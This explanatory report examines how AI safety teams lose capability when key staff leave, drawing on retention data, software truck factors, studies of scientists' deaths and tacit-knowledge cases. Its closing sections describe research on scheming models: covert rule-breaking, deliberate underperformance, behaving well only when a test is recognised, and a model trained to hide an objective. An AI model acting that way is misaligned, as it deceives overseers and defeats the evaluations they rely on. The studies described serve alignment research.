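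The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public professional data. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) gave the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. The yearly rates in the last column are calculated from those shares, assuming people leave at a constant pace.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied share leaving each year |
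|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The figures cover whole workforces and people who joined by about early 2023, when Anthropic was tiny and its recruits were probably unusually committed, so they may overstate how well the company retains staff now that it has hired thousands.

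No laboratory publishes a retention rate for its safety staff, so any comparison with other employees is rough. It is still fairly clear that safety staff left OpenAI faster in 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that about 47% of the people working on AGI safety had left by August, most of them within the year, while SignalFire found that 33% of all OpenAI recruits left over two years. The gap is too wide for the rough method to explain, but one exodus with a shared cause cannot establish that safety staff usually leave faster.

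There is no sign of that at Anthropic. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff there in March 2026. If they left at SignalFire's company-wide rate, about 12 or 13 would go each year, or one a month, even if nothing were wrong. Two safety staff, Sharma and Scandinaro, left publicly in early February, but ordinary turnover would produce two exits in some months. The number of unannounced departures is unknown, so the true rate could be higher.

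### A team that did not fit

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sold tools for attacking AI systems to find their flaws and for blocking harmful behaviour while the systems run (Hutchinson, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*, 25 June 2026). Fourteen weeks after that report, Gold reported that Meta was letting the Virtue AI hires go (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2 October 2026).

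A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, told Gold that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and attributed this to clashing work styles. He said Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The founders may see the matter differently. A clash of styles could mean that academics disliked a corporate schedule, or that Meta disliked what they told it.

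The planned reporting lines may have contributed to the break, though this is a guess. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the Superintelligence division. The third, Sanmi Koyejo, would report to Rob Fergus, who ran FAIR, Meta's older research laboratory. Meta had hired a team that already worked together and planned to split its leaders between two managers.

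A company can reduce key-person risk by hiring a ready-made team whose members share a skill and can cover for one another. But if the arrangement they were hired under fails, they can all leave at once.

Meta probably lost little established work, since 14 weeks is hardly long enough to build a testing programme that others depend on. It lost the capability it had planned to have and the months it might have spent training its own staff. Virtue AI had earlier worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST, and those clients also lost out if the start-up served them less well after its founders moved to Meta.

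### When the organisation closes or changes course

Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. It did some of the earliest academic research on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university said that it regularly reviews how it organises research and that scholars elsewhere at Oxford would probably continue the work.

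The freeze gave staff more than three years' warning, and they used the time. The institute's AI governance group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Anders Sandberg, one of the longest-serving researchers, wrote a final report on the institute's work and its mistakes. He thought that the institute, despite its worldwide reputation, had invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty.

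A slow closure damages a team before its last day. During a hiring freeze, people who leave can't be replaced, and those who can most easily find other jobs tend to leave first. By 2024 little of the institute was left for a successor to take over, although many of its former members were still working on the same questions elsewhere.

On the day the institute closed, the US Department of Commerce announced that Paul Christiano would be head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, in 2021. His departure could have ended ARC, but it had already spun off its testing group as METR, under Beth Barnes, so that work no longer depended on him. Jacob Hilton, a colleague who, like Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, took over ARC's remaining work, which was theoretical research on explaining a model's behaviour mathematically.

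ARC's research programme continued after Christiano, its founder, left for government. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing, a question that came out of ARC's existing agenda. Few safety teams lose a founder under such good conditions. A move to government has a date set in advance and leaves nobody with a grievance, and Christiano's successor already worked at ARC.

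The institute Christiano joined lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its technical work continued, and that autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Then the centre lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026, Collin Burns left after less than a week as director, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). He is apparently the same researcher who led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarised a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

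Caution is reasonable when a director would be judging his former employer's models, but most people with first-hand experience of testing such models gained it at the companies that build them. A government that rules them out has far fewer people to choose from and gives the next candidate with that background a reason to stay in industry.

Chris Fall, who had held senior science posts at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research, took over CAISI and left in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to an official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, the department expected him to leave but still had no permanent successor ready. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also became acting head of CAISI while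 he looked for one.

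## How much does a group lose when a central member goes?

Knowing why someone left helps an employer plan a handover but doesn't show how much work the remaining people can do. AI companies publish almost nothing that would show this for their safety teams. Open-source software projects are a better place to start because their public records show who changed each file and when.

Dependence on one person has worried software developers for decades. In 1994 an employee of the US standards agency NIST posted a made-up notice on the Python mailing list that Guido van Rossum, the programming language's creator, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells the story and proposes a way to measure such dependence automatically.

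### How to calculate a truck factor

Avelino and colleagues first work out who knows each file well enough to maintain it. They discard documentation and code copied from other projects, merge the different names that one developer may use, and trace every change to the remaining files. They then score each developer on each file with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to other systems:

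score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else has made. Creating a file counts for almost as much as seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, each by less than the one before. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has on it, so a file can have several authors.

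The procedure then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have at least one author, and repeats until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Because the procedure never tries other combinations, it can overstate the smallest number of departures that would leave fewer than half the files with an author.

Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting website GitHub. It was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had the highest, at 57. The results depended heavily on which files they counted. The truck factor of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, fell from 250 to two when they excluded the thousands of installation recipes that outside contributors supply.

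They also asked the developers whether the results were right, and got usable answers from 62 projects. In 79% of these, developers agreed at least partly that the method had picked out the main authors. Only 48% agreed even partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed thought others could take over. Some pointed out that the method gave too much credit to founders who had stopped contributing, because their old files were still there.

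### What happens when every core developer leaves

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. They counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left at some point, and about two-thirds of these losses were in projects with only one core developer.

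Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one person took on enough of the code to join the core. In 86% of the recoveries, exactly one person joined. Most of the new core members arrived within a year, and hardly any after the third year. Roughly half of the recovered projects relied only on people who had contributed before the loss, while 41% relied only on newcomers.

The other 187 projects, about a tenth of the sample, did not recover. They still received a median of 126 changes after the loss, all from minor contributors, so a manager who looked only at activity could have missed that nobody was in charge.

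Some of these developers may have been taking a break. In the 2019 sample, 18% of core developers had returned after a gap of more than a year. In a separate study of 18 projects, developers who abandoned a project had an estimated 35–55% chance of returning, according to *Myth* (2024), a paper that questions whether losing core developers is critical.

An AI safety team might recover more or less often than these projects. A company can pay someone to take over, and Avelino and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to software with financial backing. But 53% of the rescuers they surveyed took on the work because they already used the software. A company's internal safety tests have no outside users who could step in, and an outsider can't study them before taking the job. Even in open-source projects, rescuers commonly complained that they could not get permission to change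 the main copy of the code.

### An invented team of six

The method also works for a team's tasks if someone records who designed each task and who has carried it out or revised it since. Suppose a safety team has six people and eight tasks. Ana wrote the software that runs the team's tests and has changed it 10 times since. Boris has changed it 10 times and Chidi four times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64 − 0.321 × ln(15), which is 5.16. Boris scores 4.06, or 79% of Ana's score, so both count as authors. Chidi's score of 2.97 is too low to count as an author.

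Doing the same for the other tasks might give this result:

| Task | Authors | Covered without Ana? | Covered without Ana and Boris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the test software | Ana, Boris | Yes | No |
| Test for help with biological weapons | Ana | No | No |
| Test for skill at cyberattacks | Boris | Yes | No |
| Test for deception | Ana | No | No |
| Monitor the model's written reasoning | Boris, Chidi | Yes | Yes |
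| Write the system card | Dina, Emil | Yes | Yes |
| Deal with outside testers | Dina | Yes | Yes |
| Decide whether a doubtful result is real | Ana | No | No |
| **Tasks covered** | | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** |

Ana is an author of four of the eight tasks, more than anyone else, so the calculation removes her first. Five tasks still have an author, which is more than half. Boris is next, with three tasks. Without him as well, only three tasks have an author, which is less than half, so the truck factor is two. Farah, the sixth member, joined recently and is not yet an author of any task.

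The median for the 133 GitHub projects is also two, but this team's manager would be wrong to take comfort from that. Five of the eight tasks have only one author, and at least one of those five would stop if any one of Ana, Boris or Dina left. If Ana left, Boris could still run the cyberattack tests, but nobody could tell whether a doubtful result was real.

Some of the surveyed developers criticised the method for treating all files as equally important. A program may run for months while nobody looks after a third of its files, but oversight fails if any essential step is missing. A safety team should therefore count the smallest number of people whose departure would stop at least one essential task, which is one for Ana's team.

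### Deaths of scientists and inventors

Software logs can't show how much a departure harmed a project, because people often leave projects that are already declining. Economists avoid this problem by studying losses unrelated to how the work was going, usually deaths.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They traced 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at US medical schools and matched 96% of them to a similar scientist whose own eminent coauthor had not died. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the death. This difference-in-differences design cancels out trends that affected both groups, such as ageing or the growth in scientific publishing.

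The coauthors' output, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal, fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Excluding papers written with the scientist who died, it fell by about 5%. The effect became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and there was no sign of recovery.

Losing a partner on a current project can't explain all of this, because on average the coauthors had last published with the scientist about nine years earlier. There was also no evidence that coauthors' output fell more if the scientist was connected to the panels that award research grants or had worked at the same institution. Similarity of subject mattered more. On the paper's coefficients, output fell by roughly 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose own research overlapped most with the dead scientist's, and by about 6% among the rest. That gap is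 only just statistically significant, but it fits the paper's conclusion that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied inventors in general, not just stars. They used US tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each to a living inventor with the same birth year and number of patent applications, and assigned that person a "placebo" death in the same year. They then followed about 14,000 co-inventors of the deceased and about 13,000 co-inventors of the living matches.

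Eight years after losing a co-inventor, inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The earnings loss is roughly half the value of an extra year of schooling. Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to "team-specific capital", the skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only in a particular collaboration. They found that people build this capital as they learn to work together over several projects, and they rejected the alternative that some pairs are well matched from the start. An equally skilled replacement would therefore start with much less of it.

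### The scientists dismissed in 1933

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts within two years, according to History News Network's *Unusual Research Finding From Nazi Policies at Universities*. Losses varied widely between departments for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare departments that lost many people with those that lost few or none.

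In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that those who kept their jobs became less productive when colleagues at their own university were dismissed. An earlier version with the same title found that the quality of a professor's coauthors mattered a great deal, wherever the coauthors worked, and that doctoral students depended heavily on the quality of their local faculty. The students of highly cited professors suffered most.

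Whole departments did lose output. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did much more damage than the average dismissal.

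### When outsiders move in

A star scientist's death can help a field while hurting the star's collaborators. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They grouped each scientist's recent papers by topic into narrow subfields, 3,076 in all, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had lived.

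After a star scientist died, papers by their former collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, the rise made up for the fall within five years. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had not been active in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on different sources, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited.

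The stars had rarely blocked newcomers deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant review panels, and only three had recently edited journals. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so the researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They conclude in the abstract that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

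About half of the scientists died after a long illness, which gave them time to prepare younger colleagues to take over. The main results held for both expected and sudden deaths, so warning did not prevent outsiders from moving in. But the study did not measure how well anyone had used the time.

### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Who was lost | Who lost output | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
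| *Superstar Extinction* | 112 eminent scientists | Coauthors, by about 8% | No extra loss for coauthors at the same institution |
| *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* | 452 eminent scientists | Collaborators, by 20.7% within the subfield | Other scientists in the subfield gained 8.6% |
| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 inventors | Co-inventors, by 15% in citation-weighted patents | Other inventors at the same firm |
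| Waldinger | Scientists dismissed by the Nazi government | Departments and doctoral students | Professors who lost only local colleagues |

All of these studies suggest that losing someone from the same building matters much less than losing a collaborator. Their results differ on how much worse the loss is after a close working relationship. Jaravel and colleagues found greater damage to inventors who had worked extensively with the person who died. In *Superstar Extinction*, scientists who had written ten or more papers with the star lost little more than those who had written one or two, and the difference was not statistically significant. The closest coauthors may have had more people to turn to, since they partly made up for the loss by publishing more with others, although that estimate is also imprecise.

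The dismissals hurt doctoral students, while the former trainees in *Superstar Extinction*, who already had faculty posts when their mentors died, suffered no extra loss. Together, these results suggest that a central person's departure does the most harm to people who are still learning the job.

German departments lost output for years, even though the professors who stayed were unaffected. This was probably because the replacements did not match the work the dismissed members would have done.

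The studies of deaths measure only the survivors, so they leave out the dead member's own work, which may be the largest loss. Suppose nine members of a group each produce one unit of work and a tenth produces three, for a total of 12. If the tenth leaves and the others become 8% less productive, the group loses 3 units from the leaver and about 0.7 from the others, or 31% of its output. The leaver's own work is about four-fifths of that loss. This example probably overstates the leaver's share for a close-knit team, because the 8% comes from coauthors who had mostly stopped working with the star.

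### Which findings apply to AI safety teams?

Most exits in AI safety differ from the deaths and dismissals in these studies because many researchers who leave OpenAI or Anthropic go on working on the same problems for a competitor. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, is the closest comparison. It examines US inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive.

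The result fits the exits from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Several members moved to Anthropic, where they could keep working together, while OpenAI's remaining researchers lost them as partners. The damage from these broken partnerships may have been small, though, because Jaravel and colleagues found that partnerships become more valuable over several projects, and the team existed for only ten months. A group that had worked together for five years would lose more.

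How much former colleagues lose probably depends on what the departing member is allowed to say. Someone who joins a university or a company that publishes its research still shares ideas with everyone, including former colleagues. The old employer still loses conversations about its own models, because confidentiality rules stop former employees from discussing them. If the person joins a secretive company, former colleagues may lose nearly as much as in the studies of deaths.

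A death also leaves the group's working conditions unchanged. When a researcher resigns over a management decision, those who stay lose a colleague and still have to work under that decision. Their output may fall by more than the studies suggest, but only part of the fall would be due to the departure. A simple before-and-after comparison at an AI company could not separate the effect of the departure from the effect of the decision.

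The studies also measure papers and patents over several years. In *Superstar Extinction*, the decline in coauthors' output took three or four years to become clear, long enough for ten or more major launches at OpenAI's average pace. A safety team can tolerate 8% fewer papers, but it is in greater danger if nobody can do the departed member's part of the work when the next model arrives. The findings on lost tasks and slow replacement therefore matter more than those on remaining colleagues' output.

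Departures could plausibly open up AI safety research to new ideas. The field is small, and a few well-known people influence which problems newcomers choose. If outsiders hesitate to challenge them, as they did in the life sciences, a departure could make room for different approaches. University groups took up weak-to-strong generalization after the Superalignment team published its code, but they might have done so without any departures.

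But researchers who change employers keep their reputations. In the 2019 study, outsiders entered a field after a dominant researcher died, whereas Jan Leike is as prominent at Anthropic as he was at OpenAI. Any opening is more likely to appear inside the company a researcher leaves, where a successor may feel freer to drop the old agenda. Dropping it could help if it had stopped producing results, but could be a loss if management had simply found it inconvenient.

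Azoulay and colleagues also warned against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as high-energy physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do most of the work. Research on the most capable AI models looks more like high-energy physics than like the small laboratories they studied. They found tentative signs that fewer outsiders entered subfields whose members often worked together. Many AI safety researchers know one another and have worked for the same few employers.

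AI safety may also not have time to wait for newcomers. In the life sciences, newcomers took about five years to make up for the fall in collaborators' papers, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. They could start at any time, using published work and their own laboratories. Outsiders can do the same with a published method for supervising AI, but they can't take over the checks on an unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

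## Why is expert judgment hard to hand over?

An outsider with access to an unreleased model would still need to know what the company's own testers know. Some of that knowledge is in test code and reports, but the rest is tacit, and a departing colleague cannot simply write it down for a successor.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn pushes them upright again. Polanyi worked out that for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off, because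 nobody can do the calculation in time.

Expert judgment can be hard to hand over because nobody has written the knowledge down, or because it can't be written down. A company can fix the first problem by giving the expert a few free weeks to write before they leave, but that won't fix the second.

### A laser that nobody could build from the articles

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how a new laser spread from a Canadian defence laboratory to seven laboratories in Britain. He chose it because it was easy to tell whether the laser worked. The TEA laser was a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, which most specialists had thought impossible. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days.

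Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or a researcher had moved between the two for a while. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

The people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory recognized only because of his earlier experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought insignificant. In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained that lasers built from articles had failed because the lead to the electrode was too long. A circuit diagram shows that two parts connect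 but doesn't normally show how long the wire should be.

Experts could also make the task look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one British group found impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes cut roughly using templates and a file, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

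Some of the missing knowledge was held back rather than tacit in Polanyi's sense. The universities were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins also admitted that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well, because the scientists had learned little of the relevant skill as students. Both caveats make the case more relevant to AI safety, which is also new and takes place largely inside competing companies.

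### Sapphire, silk thread and trust

Collins found a second case among physicists who wanted to build better gravitational-wave detectors. They needed mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means that it keeps vibrating long after it is set ringing. A group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that for about 20 years, nobody outside Moscow measured more than about 50 million.

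Members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading, but by then the Glasgow team believed the Russian results. They had watched how carefully the Russians worked, and Chekhov had correctly predicted that a change would make a measurement worse.

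That trust soon came under strain. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow, and the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but never measured more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They kept trying, and in June 1999, when Chekhov was back in Glasgow for another week, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

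Chekhov passed on a mixture of tricks and habits. He hung the crystal on a very short thread of fine silk instead of piano wire. He did exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists found that only some of them had suitable skin. Above all, he was patient. The Glasgow team had tended to accept a value once several runs agreed on it, but Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

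An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not the only way to replicate the result. If the Russians had been wrong, the Glasgow team's trust in them would have led to months of wasted work. But Collins noted that a faulty set-up usually makes Q look too low, so a high reading was less likely to be a mistake.

He sorted the knowledge that passes through personal contact into five kinds. The examples from a safety team in this table are invented.

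| Kind of knowledge | Why it doesn't reach the newcomer | Example from a safety team | Could a leaver write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or has no room to publish it | Why the team dropped an embarrassing test | Yes, if the company allows it |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | A test gives false alarms when the time limit is short | Yes, after the right question |
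| Ostensive | Someone has to point at it | What a suspicious transcript looks like | Partly, with marked-up examples |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Always restarting the computer between runs | No, until somebody discovers why it matters |
| Uncognizable | People can do it but cannot know how | Sensing that a sentence is oddly phrased | No |

Collins suggested an easy improvement: scientists could publish how hard a result was to get. They might report, for example, that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A newcomer who has failed ten times would then know whether to worry. Reports on AI tests could include the same kind of information, which would help a successor even if it didn't explain the technique.

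### What it took to make Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. Production stopped around 1990. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make it again to keep the W76 in service longer.

By then the agency had few records of how its predecessors had made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production experience had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. Only a small pilot plant survived. According to a Los Alamos weapons laboratory account summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant, but their Fogbank came out purer than the original. An impurity in the old material turned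 out to be essential, so they had to change the process to put it back.

People could follow the process from the surviving records, but the records contained no warning about the impurity. The original workers probably didn't know that it mattered either. If so, this was unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense, and exit interviews with all of them would have missed it. Continuous production might have preserved the impurity without anyone understanding why, because people who keep making a material tend to stick with ingredients that work.

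The NNSA approved the recovered process in 2008, about eight years after deciding to restart. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop a substitute material
- $24 million to keep the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills

About a third of the money therefore went toward a different plant, partly to have a second group of skilled people ready when the material finally arrived.

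The agency disputed the auditors' account of lost knowledge, denying that it had forgotten the recipe but agreeing that retirements had made rebuilding harder. Its statement is reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The Center argued separately that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

The audit partly supports both views. The NNSA knew in 2000 that it lacked the skill and allowed two years to relearn it in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. The agency also stopped funding work at the pilot plant for a time and put off work on the substitute material until 2007. GAO observed that the late opening corresponded almost exactly to the delay in the whole programme. The agency needed the two years because it had lost experienced people, and poor management then cut that time to about one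 year. An AI company that has to rebuild a testing skill between launches could easily make the same mistake.

### Can a skill disappear altogether?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the bomb's spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them later would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying them.

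An American experiment from the 1960s seems to count against this. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified material. Within about three years, they produced a design that looked workable. But they never had to build it, and building is where Collins's laser scientists got stuck. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the first designers.

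Another difficulty is that practice seldom stops completely. The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, but its weapons scientists continued with computer simulations. Gusterson (2005) described them trying to train newcomers to maintain devices they could not test, and wrote that even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. The community survived, but its members had lost the most direct way to check their judgments.

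Good records can also slow the loss. Detailed production records from Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, still help staff, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* (Foreign Policy in Focus) quotes Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, who accepted that the knowledge may never vanish from the world but thought that a country could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long break.

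Claims on both sides of this argument can also be self-serving. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, pointed out that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their positions tend to follow their interests. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, criticized the use of the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads. At AI companies, researchers gain bargaining power by saying they are irreplaceable, while managers who say the researchers are easy to replace avoid an awkward question about succession.

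The uninvention argument fits AI safety better in a narrow form than in a strict one, since companies will go on testing models whoever leaves. If only two people at a company can interpret a certain kind of test and both leave, the company can still run the test, but their successors may have to rediscover what the results mean.

### When experience produces good judgment

People working on the laser, the sapphire and the warhead material could tell fairly clearly whether they had succeeded, so the skilled ones knew they were skilled. Feedback in AI safety is less clear, so someone who has spent ten years judging whether AI models are safe may have learned a great deal, or may only have become more confident.

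In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other experts make good decisions, set out to resolve their disagreement about expert intuition. They agreed that people can learn reliable intuitions when a situation contains regular patterns that predict what will happen, and when they have enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those patterns. Experienced neonatal nurses, for example, can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests confirm it. People who pick individual shares or forecast distant political events don't get the same chance to develop reliable intuitions, because the patterns are too weak. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that an expert can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another.

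Alignment researchers get quicker and clearer feedback on some judgments than on others. A researcher who repairs a broken test learns within minutes whether the repair worked. Someone who tries to get a model past its safeguards finds out almost as fast, although the next model may behave differently. Telling a real warning from a quirk of the test is harder, but rerunning the test under changed conditions often helps.

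People who choose a team's research problems get much slower feedback. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team long before its four-year deadline, so its leaders never found out whether their plan would have worked. Feedback is weakest on the most serious question, whether a capable model is concealing what it would do if nobody were watching. Reviewers can learn from their false alarms much more easily than from their misses, because colleagues will probably investigate an alarm, while a wrongly approved model may cause no harm for months, or may cause harm that nobody connects with the approval.

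The patterns experts learn to recognize also change. OpenAI's frequent launches give its testers plenty of practice, but habits that worked for reading earlier models' written reasoning could mislead them about Astra, which can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

Researchers can create some of the missing feedback by planting a flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Because whoever plants the flaw knows the answer, a team could run such exercises regularly and score its reviewers. However, the exercises can cover only flaws that people have already thought of.

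An employer that never tested an expert's judgment may not know how much it loses when the expert leaves. That judgment may have been excellent or little better than a careful beginner's, and the company will probably assume whichever is more convenient. Planting flaws in work the expert reviews is one of the few ways to find out before they leave.

### Has the model improved, or has it noticed the test?

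Suppose a company trains a model not to deceive people, and the model then misbehaves much less often in tests. It may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The company's launch decision depends on which is true.

This happened in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). (Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, is one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026.) The team was worried about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, or deliberately doing badly in a test. They taught two OpenAI models to read a short set of principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting,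 then ran the models through 26 kinds of test that differed from the training.

Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, and unawareness made them more likely. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

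Some arithmetic shows how far the awareness explanation can go. Let p be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose, as an extreme case, that it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate b in the rest, then

observed rate = (1 − p) × b

Suppose o3 recognised 20% of the tests before training, which is an invented figure. Then b, the rate on tests it didn't recognise, would have to be 16.25% to produce the observed rate of 13%. If training changed only the model's ability to recognise tests, b would stay at 16.25%, and the model would have to recognise about 97.5% of the tests for the observed rate to fall to 0.4%.

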